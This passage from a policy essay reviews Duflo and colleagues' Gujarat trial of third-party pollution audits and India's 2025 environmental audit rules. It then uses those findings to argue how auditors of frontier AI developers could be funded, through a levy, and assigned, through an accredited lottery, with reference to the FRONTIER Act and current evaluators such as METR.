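Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants in the old system. The auditors at these plants did not know this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay. The comparison showed a stark difference for particulates, the small particles in smoke.

| Particulate reading at plants in the old system | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
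|---|---|---|
| Above the limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre | 7% | 59% |
| Just below it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |
| Further below it | 20% | 22% |

The backchecks rule out the main innocent explanation for this clustering, which is that plants had set their equipment to only just comply. If most plants had really been running just below the limit, the colleges would have found the same cluster.

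The backchecks also found more very low readings than the auditors did. An auditor who wanted to please a client had no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier. Many auditors probably didn't measure the smoke properly and wrote down a figure that would attract no attention.

Across all the air and water pollutants, auditors reported that about 85% of readings were within the limit, but only about 56% of backcheck readings were. Duflo and colleagues treat the 29-percentage-point difference as the rate of false passes. Ordinary variation between the two visits should not inflate this figure, because for each plant that passed on the day of the audit and failed ten days later, there should be another that did the reverse.

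However, plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the backcheck would be. Some may have switched on their pollution controls for the auditor, as one plant in Surat seems to have done when officials came to take samples by hand. The auditor's low reading would then have been accurate. This could explain part of the gap, but it probably does not explain why nearly three-quarters of the particulate readings fell in such a narrow band.

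### How the auditors changed

The gap between auditors and backchecks fell from 29 percentage points under the old system to about 5 under the new one, a reduction of 81%. Auditors' average reading was 0.30 standard deviations below the backchecks under the old system, and the new system removed nearly 70% of that difference.

Some false reporting continued under the new system. For water pollutants, auditors still reported compliance about 11 percentage points more often than backchecks found it. For air pollutants, that gap had closed, but a suspicious share of auditors' particulate readings, 39%, still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of backcheck readings.

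In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at the same time. When working under the new system, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit. The plants in the new system were not dirtier, so the difference was in the reporting.

This comparison rules out the possibility that the new system simply attracted more honest firms, because the same firms reported differently under the two systems. It also rules out higher fees as the explanation, since the extra money should have improved a firm's audits in both systems. The result casts doubt on the idea that bad audits come mainly from a few bad firms, which was part of Verra's defense of its carbon auditors.

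The evidence is less precise when Duflo and colleagues compare each firm's readings directly with backchecks, because they had far fewer pairs of readings. The estimated improvement is 0.15 standard deviations, and a difference that large would appear by chance about 12% of the time if the new system had no effect. It is very well established that firms reported more violations under the new system, and likely but less certain that the same firms became more accurate.

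Missing reports could also have distorted the results. In each of the two years, about 30% of the plants in the new system filed no audit. The share was similar in the old system, so the new system did not increase filing. Some of the plants that didn't file were exempt or had closed, but others protested or took the risk. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of plant that filed, false passes still fell, by 19 percentage points rather than 23.

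### How the plants changed

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 of the plants. Their analysis excluded plants in a separate trial of extra inspections, to isolate the effect of the audits.

Plants in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, describes the result as a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", which makes the evidence on air sound stronger than it is.

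The average also depends heavily on a few extreme readings at plants in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 0.5% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.14 standard deviations. Capping the top 1% shrank it to 0.11, which is only just distinguishable from chance. They argue that the extreme readings are real, because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also far above average. That is a good reason to keep the readings in the analysis, but the result is still fragile because it halves when the top 1% of readings are capped.

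Compliance hardly improved. About 57% of readings were within the limit at plants in the old system, and the share was less than three percentage points higher at plants in the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Pollution can fall without more plants meeting the limit if the reductions happen at plants far above it. Organic pollution in waste water averaged 191 milligrams per litre in the backchecks of plants without further treatment. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would cut that by about 43, to 148, a substantial improvement but still almost five times the limit of 30.

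The pattern across plants fits this explanation. The new system made almost no difference to the cleanest three-quarters of readings, while the highest readings fell by more than half a standard deviation. The estimates for any one level of pollution are imprecise, but the trend is clear. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so the dirtiest plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

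### Which part of the package mattered?

Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced the lottery, the central pool and the backchecks together, then tied pay to accuracy for all the auditors in the new system a year later. They judged their sample too small to test the changes separately. Testing every combination of the four would have left only about 30 plants in each of 16 groups.

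Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depended on the others. If a central pool pays but plants still choose their auditors, plants will look for lenient ones. Backchecks would then be a weak deterrent, because an auditor with a reputation for leniency would keep winning work. Assigning auditors by lottery removes that advantage, but they can't do the job if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the samples. And if the fee isn't fixed, an auditor the plant can't dismiss could demand extra money in return for a good report.

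Higher pay without backchecks would probably have achieved little. The researchers estimate that switching to proper measurements would have cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit, but the new system paid only about 21,000 more than the old one. The average auditor could have made more money by accepting the higher fee and still inventing the readings, or could have shared the extra money with the plant. Backchecks made both choices riskier, so a plant would have had to offer a larger bribe to make them worthwhile.

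This reasoning is persuasive, but it comes from economic theory and knowledge of the market, and it doesn't show that a regulator must adopt all four parts. A lottery, a fixed fee that the plant pays directly, and regular backchecks might have worked just as well. The trial can't confirm that or rule it out.

Accuracy pay started a year after the other changes, which provides some direct evidence about its effect. The pollution that auditors reported in the new system declined during the first year, jumped when accuracy pay began, and then declined again. The jump was 0.257 standard deviations relative to plants in the old system (standard error 0.092). Since auditors had been reporting too little pollution, Duflo and colleagues interpret higher readings as more accurate. The jump remained when they allowed for more complicated trends over time.

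But the researchers did not choose at random which auditors would receive accuracy pay, so anything else that changed for the new system at the start of the second year could also explain the jump. Plants drew new auditors, for example, and more firms took part. The researchers had also shown auditors how the formula worked by applying it to each auditor's first-year readings, and learning their scores may have made auditors more careful even without the money.

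The season could matter too, since reported pollution was highest at the start of both years. Reports from the old system show no such pattern, but they don't rule out a seasonal effect, because many of those readings seem to have been invented and might not have followed the seasons. Two years of data are too few to settle this.

The jump is therefore suggestive evidence that accuracy pay helped, but it is much weaker than the evidence for the package as a whole. Some improvement was probably possible without accuracy pay, because auditors in the new system reported more pollution from the start of the trial, when everyone received the same flat fee.

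Duflo and colleagues found what they call tentative evidence that backchecks on their own also made auditors more accurate. When the colleges unexpectedly began visiting plants in the old system, audit firms that had recently had a client backchecked became more accurate at other plants in that system. There was no such change in the new system, where backchecks were already routine. The firms may have realised that their work could now be checked anywhere.

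### Would it last, and was it worth the money?

The trial lasted two years, which may be too short to show how people would learn to get around the new system. Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors. A college that repeatedly checked the same few firms would get to know them, and a firm could offer it money or future work in exchange for a matching result.

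Collusion would be hard to detect, because the trial treated the colleges' readings as the truth. The colleges also took most of the samples in the final pollution survey, so the findings on both accuracy and pollution depend on their honesty. Nothing in the trial suggests they cheated, but a permanent system would need a way to check them.

The short duration could also have made the new system less effective, because an auditor who expected many years of well-paid work would have had more to lose by falsifying a reading than one who knew the scheme might end after the second year.

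In a rough estimate, Duflo and colleagues put the costs of the new system at about $1,300 per plant, including backchecks, the auditors' extra work and new pollution equipment. They put the benefits of lower pollution at about $7,300, for a net gain of $6,000 per plant.

They describe these numbers as "far from definitive". The estimate includes the cost of buying pollution equipment but not of running it, and the harm it assumes from each unit of pollution may be wrong for Gujarat. The benefits also depend on how far pollution fell. Using the most cautious estimate of that fall, which caps the top 1% of readings, and reducing the benefits in proportion would leave about $3,900, still three times the estimated cost. The reform therefore probably paid for itself unless the equipment was very expensive to run.

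### Gujarat's reform in 2015

The regulator adopted much of the package. According to 3ie, a non-profit that funded the trial, the regulator's leaders approved changes to the audit scheme in 2012 and issued the revised version in January 2015. The new scheme cited the study and called for randomly assigned auditors, a predetermined fee, and rechecks by academic auditors.

Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors to plants across the state, so neither the auditors nor officials can influence the choice, as J-PAL explains. In a lottery run by hand, an official who controlled the draw might sell a favourable assignment. Plants upload the finished reports through the same software.

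J-PAL says that companies in the scheme pay a fixed fee for their audits, whereas in the trial they didn't pay the auditor at all. The trial didn't test whether this change matters. It may matter little if a plant can neither choose its auditor nor negotiate the fee, since the auditor then gains nothing by pleasing the plant.

Gujarat seems to have left bonuses for accurate auditors out of the reforms it adopted. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, which announced the new guidelines, describes the random assignment and the rechecks as among the changes the trial had tested. Neither it nor 3ie mentions the bonuses.

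Neither organisation reports how accurate audits have been since 2015. Both have a stake in the reform's success, since J-PAL's researchers designed it and 3ie paid for the evaluation. Their accounts are good evidence that Gujarat changed its rules, but not that the large fall in false passes lasted after the researchers left. A new round of unannounced backchecks, with published results, would be the obvious way to find out.

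3ie usefully explains why the regulator acted. Officials, auditors and companies already agreed that the old system was failing, and the courts were watching it. The regulator had also helped to design the trial from the beginning, so its leaders already knew the people reporting the results. In 2018, India's national clean air programme encouraged other states to adopt Gujarat's revised scheme.

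### India's national rules

The national government has since put random assignment into law. The Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued on 29 August, create a national system of certified environmental auditors. These auditors can take samples, check whether companies comply with their permits, and report violations. A designated agency certifies and registers the auditors, monitors their performance, and can discipline them.

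Rule 13 requires that auditors be assigned to projects at random. Rule 12 bars them from auditing their own work or companies they have family, business or financial ties to. Both rules partly protect against auditor capture.

But rule 3(x) also lets auditors take on audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company behind the project. This might mean only that a company can request an audit, with the auditor then chosen by lottery, or it might mean that companies can also choose auditors themselves. Mongabay India takes the second reading, reporting that industries can hire auditors to check their own compliance.

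Rule 4 also makes that reading more plausible. It authorizes auditors to enter a site, take samples and obtain documents when a government body has assigned them the project, but not when a company has commissioned the audit. The ministry seems to have had two kinds of audit in mind, and an auditor working for a company would have to rely on whatever access the client allowed.

If so, the effect of privately commissioned reports depends largely on how officials use them. They would do little harm as internal advice to managers. But if a company could submit one to satisfy a regulator, it could avoid the lottery and look for a lenient auditor, as plants did in Gujarat before the trial.

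Rule 14 leaves auditors' fees and how they are paid to later government guidelines, so the rules neither create a central pool nor rule one out. Mongabay India points out that the rules do not address the conflict of interest created by how auditors are paid. A fee too low to cover the measurements could do as much damage as having the wrong party pay the auditor.

The table compares the three systems.

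| | Trial, 2009–2010 | Gujarat's scheme from 2015 | India's rules of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Lottery | Lottery run by software | Lottery, but companies may also commission audits |
| Who pays | Central pool, at a flat rate | The company, at a fixed rate | Left to later guidelines |
| Checks on the auditor | Colleges repeated 20% of readings | Academic auditors recheck work | The agency monitors performance; no set share of repeats |
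| Pay for accuracy | From the second year | Neither J-PAL nor 3ie mentions it | Left to later guidelines |

Under the national rules, government inspectors keep their existing powers. If an official's report conflicts with an auditor's, the official's report prevails under rule 16(2), provided that officials record their reasons and a senior official approves.

In *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, the law students Nida Adeel and Viraj Thakur object that this reduces the private audits to advice. The objection seems only partly right, since a backcheck is useful because it can show that an auditor was wrong. The danger is that an official could override an accurate audit without new measurements, because the rule calls for reasons but not a repeat test.

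Adeel and Thakur's complaint about secrecy is stronger, because the rules require a public register of auditors but not the publication of their reports. An auditor who discloses confidential information without authorisation also commits professional misconduct. Residents and researchers may therefore be unable to compare an audit with their own measurements, and will have to trust officials to notice a false pass.

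The national system had barely started by mid-2026. On 18 March, the ministry designated the National Productivity Council, a government-backed body, to run it for five years, according to the council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*. The council's tasks include setting examinations, registering auditors and monitoring their work, as The Week's *National Productivity Council to act as designated agency for environment audit* (2026) reports. In a notice dated 26 May, the council told prospective auditors that application forms "will be available soon".

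Ten days later, the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, told the news agency ANI that the government now required companies with environmental permission to submit an audit. He predicted that the audits would help existing industries follow the rules better, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026). He had no results to support that prediction because auditors were still waiting to apply.

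Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than the wording of the rules. Mongabay India reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant in March 2025. The government introduced private auditors partly to make up for this shortage, but somebody still has to check the auditors and act on what they find. Ashok Kumar Ghosh, a former chairman of the Bihar Pollution Control Board, told Mongabay India that even if auditors report violations, the pollution authorities "will need to do something about it".

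## Who should pay and assign the auditors of AI developers?

In Gujarat's trial, plants neither chose nor paid their auditors, so the results can't show which change mattered more. An AI regulator could make only one of these changes. Developers could pay a fixed fee to an auditor chosen by lottery, as plants in Gujarat do now, or they could choose their own auditor and have a common fund pay it. The six companies that signed the White House accord will keep control of both the choice of auditor and the payment.

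Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays. Duflo and colleagues argued that plants in Gujarat would look for lenient auditors even if a fund paid the bill, as long as the plants could still choose. If a developer paid a fixed fee but could neither choose nor dismiss its auditor, it would have much less to offer in return for a lenient report. Mayhew and Pike's laboratory experiment, in which auditors behaved better when investors hired and fired them, also suggests that who chooses the auditor matters. But payment determines how much testing an auditor can afford, and a payer who sets the budget every year can punish a strict auditor by cutting it.

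### Who gains from a lenient finding?

A developer has the most to gain from a lenient finding about its own model. If each week of delay costs it $10 million in sales, an auditor's request for four more weeks of work on safeguards would cost it $40 million, many times the price of the audit. But if developers pay for audits, nobody has to set up a new body to collect the money, and the company that creates the risk bears the cost.

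Under an industry levy, developers pay into a central pool that funds the auditors. Each developer still wants a lenient finding about itself, but its contribution stays the same whatever the auditor reports. As a group, developers would like cheap, undemanding audits and might press whoever runs the pool to keep fees low, but they would also suffer if one careless developer caused a disaster and governments then restricted them all.

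*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pool of this kind, called the AI Assessment Fund. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution the paper estimates at roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund and set the qualifications for assessors. The fund would select and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period.

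The weak point is how the fund would start. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to convene the founding members and provide the first money. A company that joins voluntarily could threaten to leave, which would give it influence over the people who choose its auditor. A legislature could remove that threat by making the levy compulsory and fixing the rate in advance.

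A government that pays auditors from taxes does not profit from selling the models. However, its ministers may want AI companies to invest in the country, and its armed forces may already use the models, so it might not welcome a damaging finding about a leading domestic developer. Budgets also change with elections. Tax funding seems best suited to tests that draw on classified knowledge about weapons, which governments would be reluctant to share with private firms.

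Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention, because an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. Suppose an insurer covers up to $100 million of damage and believes the chance of a claim that large is 1% a year. It should charge at least $1 million a year. If a lenient audit has hidden a true chance of 3%, it should have charged at least $3 million, and at a premium of $1 million it loses $2 million a year on average.

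But the insurer has no reason to care about damage beyond the limit of its policy. If a model caused $10 billion of harm, this insurer would pay for 1% of it. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI risks could be global, unlike car accidents, and that insurers' incentives depend on laws that make developers liable for the harm they cause. Insurers could pay for audits for ordinary failures, such as leaked data or faulty code, but they are a less promising source of funding for audits for catastrophic risk.

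Customers also have only a partial interest in strict audits. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that audits should serve the businesses that use AI as well as the companies that build it. A hospital, for example, would lose from a lenient finding about errors in medical advice, but it would lose very little from one about biological weapons, because most of the victims would be other people. A hospital that had built its software around the model might even prefer not to delay the next version. Each customer could also wait for others to pay for an audit and then read the result.

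Philanthropists usually have no product at stake, although some may own shares in AI companies. Those who give because they fear AI may prefer auditors who find dangers, which is a bias against developers. Philanthropic funding is also hard to predict, and Koivula and Tlaie think it is too small to sustain the number of assessors that AI will need.

A compulsory levy therefore looks like the best main source of money for audits of catastrophic risk, because it could raise enough and no developer could pay less by getting a better result. This argument rests on incentives and has little evidence behind it, since even Gujarat's trial did not test a levy. Brundage and colleagues considered most of these options but recommended none, because they found little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They did want progress by the end of 2026 towards replacing the system in which developers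 pay their own auditors, but six companies are due to hire their own auditors by that date.

### How today's testers get their money

A leading tester can refuse developers' money, as METR does. METR says it is funded mostly by donations, with a small amount from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute. It turns down donations from frontier developers and their employees, but it accepts large amounts of free model use, which it would otherwise have to buy.

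This policy is hard to sustain because METR competes with the developers for people who understand how companies train the newest models, as its head, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*. METR said in its *Progress Report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026.

Apollo Research also began with philanthropic grants. Brundage and colleagues report that such organisations now generally combine philanthropy with payments from frontier developers. METR's refusal of company money is therefore unusual. British taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, whose annual budget is several times what METR was seeking for its three lines of work.

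Large commercial firms are now entering the field. Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges. Anthropic then worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation business. Accenture has more staff than any of the non-profits, which would help with the shortage of auditors, but the business may be less strict with Anthropic because Anthropic helped create it. Kalkar and colleagues also report that disagreements over publishing findings already threaten the independence of these embedded evaluations.

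Evaluators have tried to protect themselves through shared contract terms. In December 2025, eight organisations, including METR, RAND, Transluce and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum. It published AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 requires that payment does not depend on the result and that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. It also protects evaluators' freedom to choose their own methods, so that they are not limited to checking tests the company has selected.

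These terms should help, especially when a small non-profit negotiates with a much richer company. They would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a pass, but not from hiring a different evaluator the next year. Brundage and colleagues recognise this when they say that rules against paying for results are not enough. METR staff helped to write the standard, so evaluators have been setting their own rules, although those rules mostly restrict what developers can do to evaluators.

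Another financial auditing rule would be hard to apply to AI. Auditors commonly treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An AI auditor that worked only for six frontier developers and charged them equally would get 16.7% of its fees from each, so all six would exceed either limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client. Paying auditors from a central pool would largely avoid the problem, because their income would not come from any one developer.

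### Who should choose the auditor?

A developer can judge better than most outsiders whether an audit firm understands its models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favours a market in which licensed verifiers build track records and compete for work. It traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, under which governments would set safety goals and licensed private regulators would compete to meet them. Such competition rewards accuracy only if buyers want it, and a developer could choose a verifier for its long record of approvals.

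A regulator could instead choose auditors suited to the problem, such as biologists for a company whose model is strong in biology. EU law allows both methods. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice hire their own outside evaluators, but the Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, as the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) notes. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still asking experts how independent and well qualified company-hired evaluators should be.

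Letting the regulator choose auditors also gives companies a reason to lobby it. A company can complain to ministers about its auditor, and officials who want to avoid complaints may stop assigning the audit firms that prompt them. A lottery removes that choice, so nobody gains by lobbying officials over a particular assignment.

If any firm could enter the lottery, developers could encourage friendly firms to enter. If three of ten entrants were friendly to a developer, that developer would have a 30% chance of being assigned one of them. The lottery could also pick a firm that couldn't do the work. An accrediting body should therefore check each firm's skills, security and finances before letting it enter. This gives officials some discretion again, but they use it before anyone knows which developer the firm will audit, so a developer would find it harder to exploit.

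The lottery would achieve little if developers could reject the result. Suppose one of five accredited auditors is lenient. A single draw gives the developer a 20% chance of getting that auditor. If the developer may dismiss an auditor without giving a reason and draw again from the rest, that chance rises to 40% with one dismissal, 80% with three and 100% with four.

An auditor should serve a fixed term, which only the assigning body can end early, and only for a serious reason such as a security breach. Resigning should also be difficult, because a developer could otherwise get rid of an unwelcome auditor by making its work unpleasant. An auditor that does leave early should have to tell the assigning body why.

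### The plan to assign credit raters

The United States came close to having companies pay for credit ratings from agencies they had not chosen. After the 2008 financial crisis, many politicians blamed rating agencies for giving high grades to risky mortgage securities whose issuers had chosen and paid the agencies. Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed a board, under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that would assign an agency to give each new security of this type its first rating. Issuers would still pay the fee, and could buy further ratings from agencies of their choice.

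The Senate approved the plan by 64 votes to 35 in May 2010. The House had passed no equivalent, and negotiators from the two chambers replaced the board in the final financial reform law with an instruction to study the idea. After the study, the SEC was required to create an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate, and to use the Senate's version unless it found a better one.

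The SEC's staff finished the study in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion. The SEC held one in May 2013 but never created the system. Critics had argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, that investors might think the government endorsed the assigned ratings, and that the board would struggle to judge which agencies were good.

Nobody tested those objections, so the episode is not evidence that assignment fails. It does show how easily a reform can disappear when a law leaves the decision to a regulator without a deadline. The old system continued by default, so the agencies that benefited from it only had to wait. A law on AI auditors could avoid this by setting a date after which developers may no longer choose their own auditors.

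The first objection still holds, including for AI. An auditor that will get the same share of the work however badly it performs has little reason to invest in better tests. The assigning body could give accurate firms more entries in the next lottery and remove inaccurate ones, if someone regularly repeats a sample of their work.

### What the new laws and bills require

American lawmakers have taken up the idea of independent verification organisations, licensed private bodies that check AI systems against set requirements. Most of their laws and proposals specify who may act as an auditor and let developers choose among those who qualify. The table draws on Kalkar and colleagues' survey of these laws and proposals.

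| Measure | Status in October 2026 | Who approves the auditors | Would developers have to use one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | The state's Government Operations Agency | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May 2026 | The state's Department of Consumer Protection, for a pilot with up to five organisations | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | No named body, but auditors must be competent and financially independent of developers | Yes, every year from 2028 |
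| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced in December 2025 | The state's attorney general | No |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft of June 2026 | The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Yes, twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | The Department of Commerce | Yes, at least twice a year for the largest |

California passed a companion law, AB 1405, that will require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Virginia has only ordered a study of whether verification organisations would be useful. Connecticut lets a company that volunteers for verification and passes use the result as supporting evidence in a civil lawsuit. This encourages companies to volunteer, but it also gives them a stronger reason to look for a lenient verifier.

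The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the federal proposals. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it with co-sponsors from both parties, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. The House referred it to committee on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and in October Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as introduced but not enacted.

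The bill would require two levels of outside checking. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years and has revenue above $50 million would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. A developer that has spent at least $10 billion and has revenue above $5 billion would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough.

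Developers would choose and pay both their yearly auditors and their verifiers. For the yearly audit, the bill bans any payment that depends on the result and bars developer and auditor from holding a financial interest in each other. Verifiers would have to disclose where their money comes from and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The bill sets no minimum term for a verifier and doesn't stop a developer from replacing one that reports too many problems, although the Commerce Department might be able to add such rules in the licensing regulations.

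Several other provisions would make it harder for a developer to benefit from a friendly verifier. The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes to a finished report before officials saw it. The department could order another assessment to confirm a verifier's findings. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out not to meet the required safety standard, but it could keep the licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix and the developer had failed to act.

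This last rule gives verifiers a strong reason to be careful, but only where someone discovers the failure. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, unless the verifier caused death or serious injury through wilful misconduct. This protection might persuade nervous firms to enter a new market, which matters when auditors are scarce, but it removes one of the usual deterrents to careless auditing.

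Finally, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether verifiers are really independent and recommend changes. The credit-rating plan similarly ended with a study in place of a rule. An annual report is better than a single study because it gives Congress repeated chances to act, but it doesn't require Congress to act.

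### A lottery for six developers

In an invented example, six developers, A to F, each need an auditor for the next three years. Five accredited firms, V to Z, have declared their conflicts of interest. V is the largest and can supply two teams, and the others can supply one each, so there are six teams for six developers.

| Auditor | Teams | Declared conflict | Cannot audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 2 | Sells security services to A | A |
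| W | 1 | Its lead auditor left B last year | B |
| X | 1 | Its senior staff own shares in C | C |
| Y | 1 | None | – |
| Z | 1 | Does consulting work for D and F | D and F |

The assigning body writes each audit team on a card and deals one card at random to each developer. V has two teams, so it has two cards. If any developer receives an auditor it can't have, the body collects all the cards and deals again. About one deal in three gives every developer a permitted auditor. Redealing every card, rather than swapping only those that cause a problem, keeps all permitted outcomes equally likely.

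Despite the conflicts, 124 outcomes are possible. In one, A gets Z, B and F both get V, C gets Y, D gets W, and E gets X. Before auditors are assigned, no developer would have more than a 43% chance of guessing its auditor correctly, so cultivating a relationship with one firm in advance would be risky.

Developers could try to manipulate the list of conflicts. If F considers W the strictest auditor, it could create a conflict by buying a little consulting from W just before the draw. If F did the same with X and Y, it would be certain to get V. The rules should ban developers from buying other services from accredited auditors, or at least make them declare any purchase long before the draw. Conflicts from shares and former jobs are harder to avoid in such a small field. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees of a developer take part as specialist subcontractors with a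 narrow task, but not as lead auditors.

A levy on the developers' AI spending pays for the audits. Suppose an audit of each of the six developers costs $5 million a year, or $30 million in total, and the pool needs another $10 million for repeat tests, disputes and its own staff. If the developers together spend $400 billion a year on AI, a levy of 0.01% raises the $40 million. A developer that spends $150 billion pays $15 million and one that spends $10 billion pays $1 million, but their audits have the same budget. An auditor earns $5 million for each team, whichever developer the team draws.

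Real companies could afford much more than this. Fortune reported in October that Alphabet planned up to $205 billion of capital spending for 2026 and Meta up to $145 billion. A 0.02% levy on those two budgets alone would raise $70 million. The 0.05% rate that Koivula and Tlaie proposed would raise $175 million, probably more than the existing auditors could usefully spend.

Capital spending is an awkward basis for the levy, however, because some developers rent much of their computing power instead of building data centres. They would pay little even if they trained the most dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act offers a better measure. To decide which developers it covers, it counts all spending on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, however it is recorded in the company's accounts. The bill would also let the Commerce Department collect fees from large developers to run a public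 register, so Congress could fund audits in a similar way.

### Are there enough auditors?

The shortage of qualified firms is just as serious when developers choose their auditors as when a lottery assigns them, because six developers need six audits either way. But a small field makes the lottery easier to predict. If only one firm is qualified and free of conflicts for a given developer, everyone knows the result before the draw.

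A greater difficulty is that a random draw could assign a firm that specialises in testing for deception to a company whose main risk is biological. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor should take responsibility for the whole audit and bring in specialists as needed. The lottery could then choose only the lead auditor. The lead auditor should pick the specialists, because if the developer picked them, it could still influence the part of the audit that matters most.

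A lottery also won't help if the auditors are so alike that all five firms would overlook the same problem. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small group of evaluators who share friends, former employers and ideas about AI risk with the developers' own staff, and they cite researchers who worry about a "monoculture". Steady money from a levy would make it easier for people from other fields, such as industrial safety or financial auditing, to start new firms.

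An auditor also has to learn how a company stores its test results, who approves a release, and how its models differ. If this takes three months, an auditor with a one-year term spends 25% of it learning. The share falls to about 8% with a three-year term and 5% with a five-year term. Most of the reduction comes from extending the term to three years, so there is little reason to keep the same auditor for a decade.

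Long terms also let friendships develop, which may have made some of the factory audits more lenient. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotation to reduce familiarity and capture. A term of three to five years with no immediate renewal seems a sensible compromise. The departing auditor could work alongside its replacement for the last month, which would shorten the new auditor's learning time.

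In a field this small, all six developers should draw their auditors at the same time, or the accredited firms should keep a few spare teams. Staggering the terms so that only two developers changed auditors each year might seem easier, but with exactly six teams, the assignments would not be random. Only the two departing teams would be free, and since neither could return to the same developer, they would have to swap.

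### Who would see the secrets, and who would run the lottery?

Developers have good reason to worry about security. Under a rotating lottery, a company might have four auditors in 12 years, and one of them might later audit a rival. Anyone who stole a frontier model could use it without its safeguards.

Auditors already have ways to reduce this risk, and none of them requires the developer to choose the auditor. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists further controls, such as background checks, company-managed devices, time limits on each session, and logs of everything an evaluator opens.

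A developer can also use security rules to control an audit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that an assessment may lose its independence if the developer has too much power over the evaluators' access, notes or records. A company that keeps an auditor's notes on its own computers could read them before the auditor reaches a conclusion. The assigning body, or a security firm it hires, should therefore decide which protections are reasonable. Kalkar and colleagues give a similar role to the body that licenses verifiers. It would check the verifiers' security and could remove the licence of any that mishandled a company's secrets.

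The most serious objection to taking the choice of auditor away from developers is that the body assigning auditors could itself be captured. An industry body might accredit only undemanding firms, and so might a government that wanted its AI companies to win a race. Choosing among the accredited firms by lottery would not help if all of them were lenient. Developers' choice would therefore be replaced by a great deal of trust in whoever decides which firms may enter the lottery.

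It helps to divide the power among several bodies. One could accredit the firms and another could collect the levy, while the draw could be public so that anyone could check it. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" like the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which was set up after the Enron scandal to oversee financial auditors. This non-profit could withdraw a firm's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. Kalkar and colleagues would add a way to challenge a finding. The administrator of a common fund would then choose a second verifier that had no part in the original work and pay it from a protected reserve.

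These measures can't guarantee independence, but developers that hire their own auditors already choose the firms in private. Even a captured assigning body would leave a public record of which firms it had accepted and refused, and outsiders could compare that record with later incidents.

### Dependence on access

METR takes no money from developers, but it depends on them for access to unreleased models. The UK AI Security Institute has the same problem despite its public funding. A levy would not help with this, because a company can refuse access however the auditor is funded.

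Nobody knows how much this dependence affects what testers publish. METR has criticised developers in public despite relying on them for access. But outsiders can't see which findings a tester softened or decided not to pursue. A tester may also come to see the company's preferred questions as the interesting ones.

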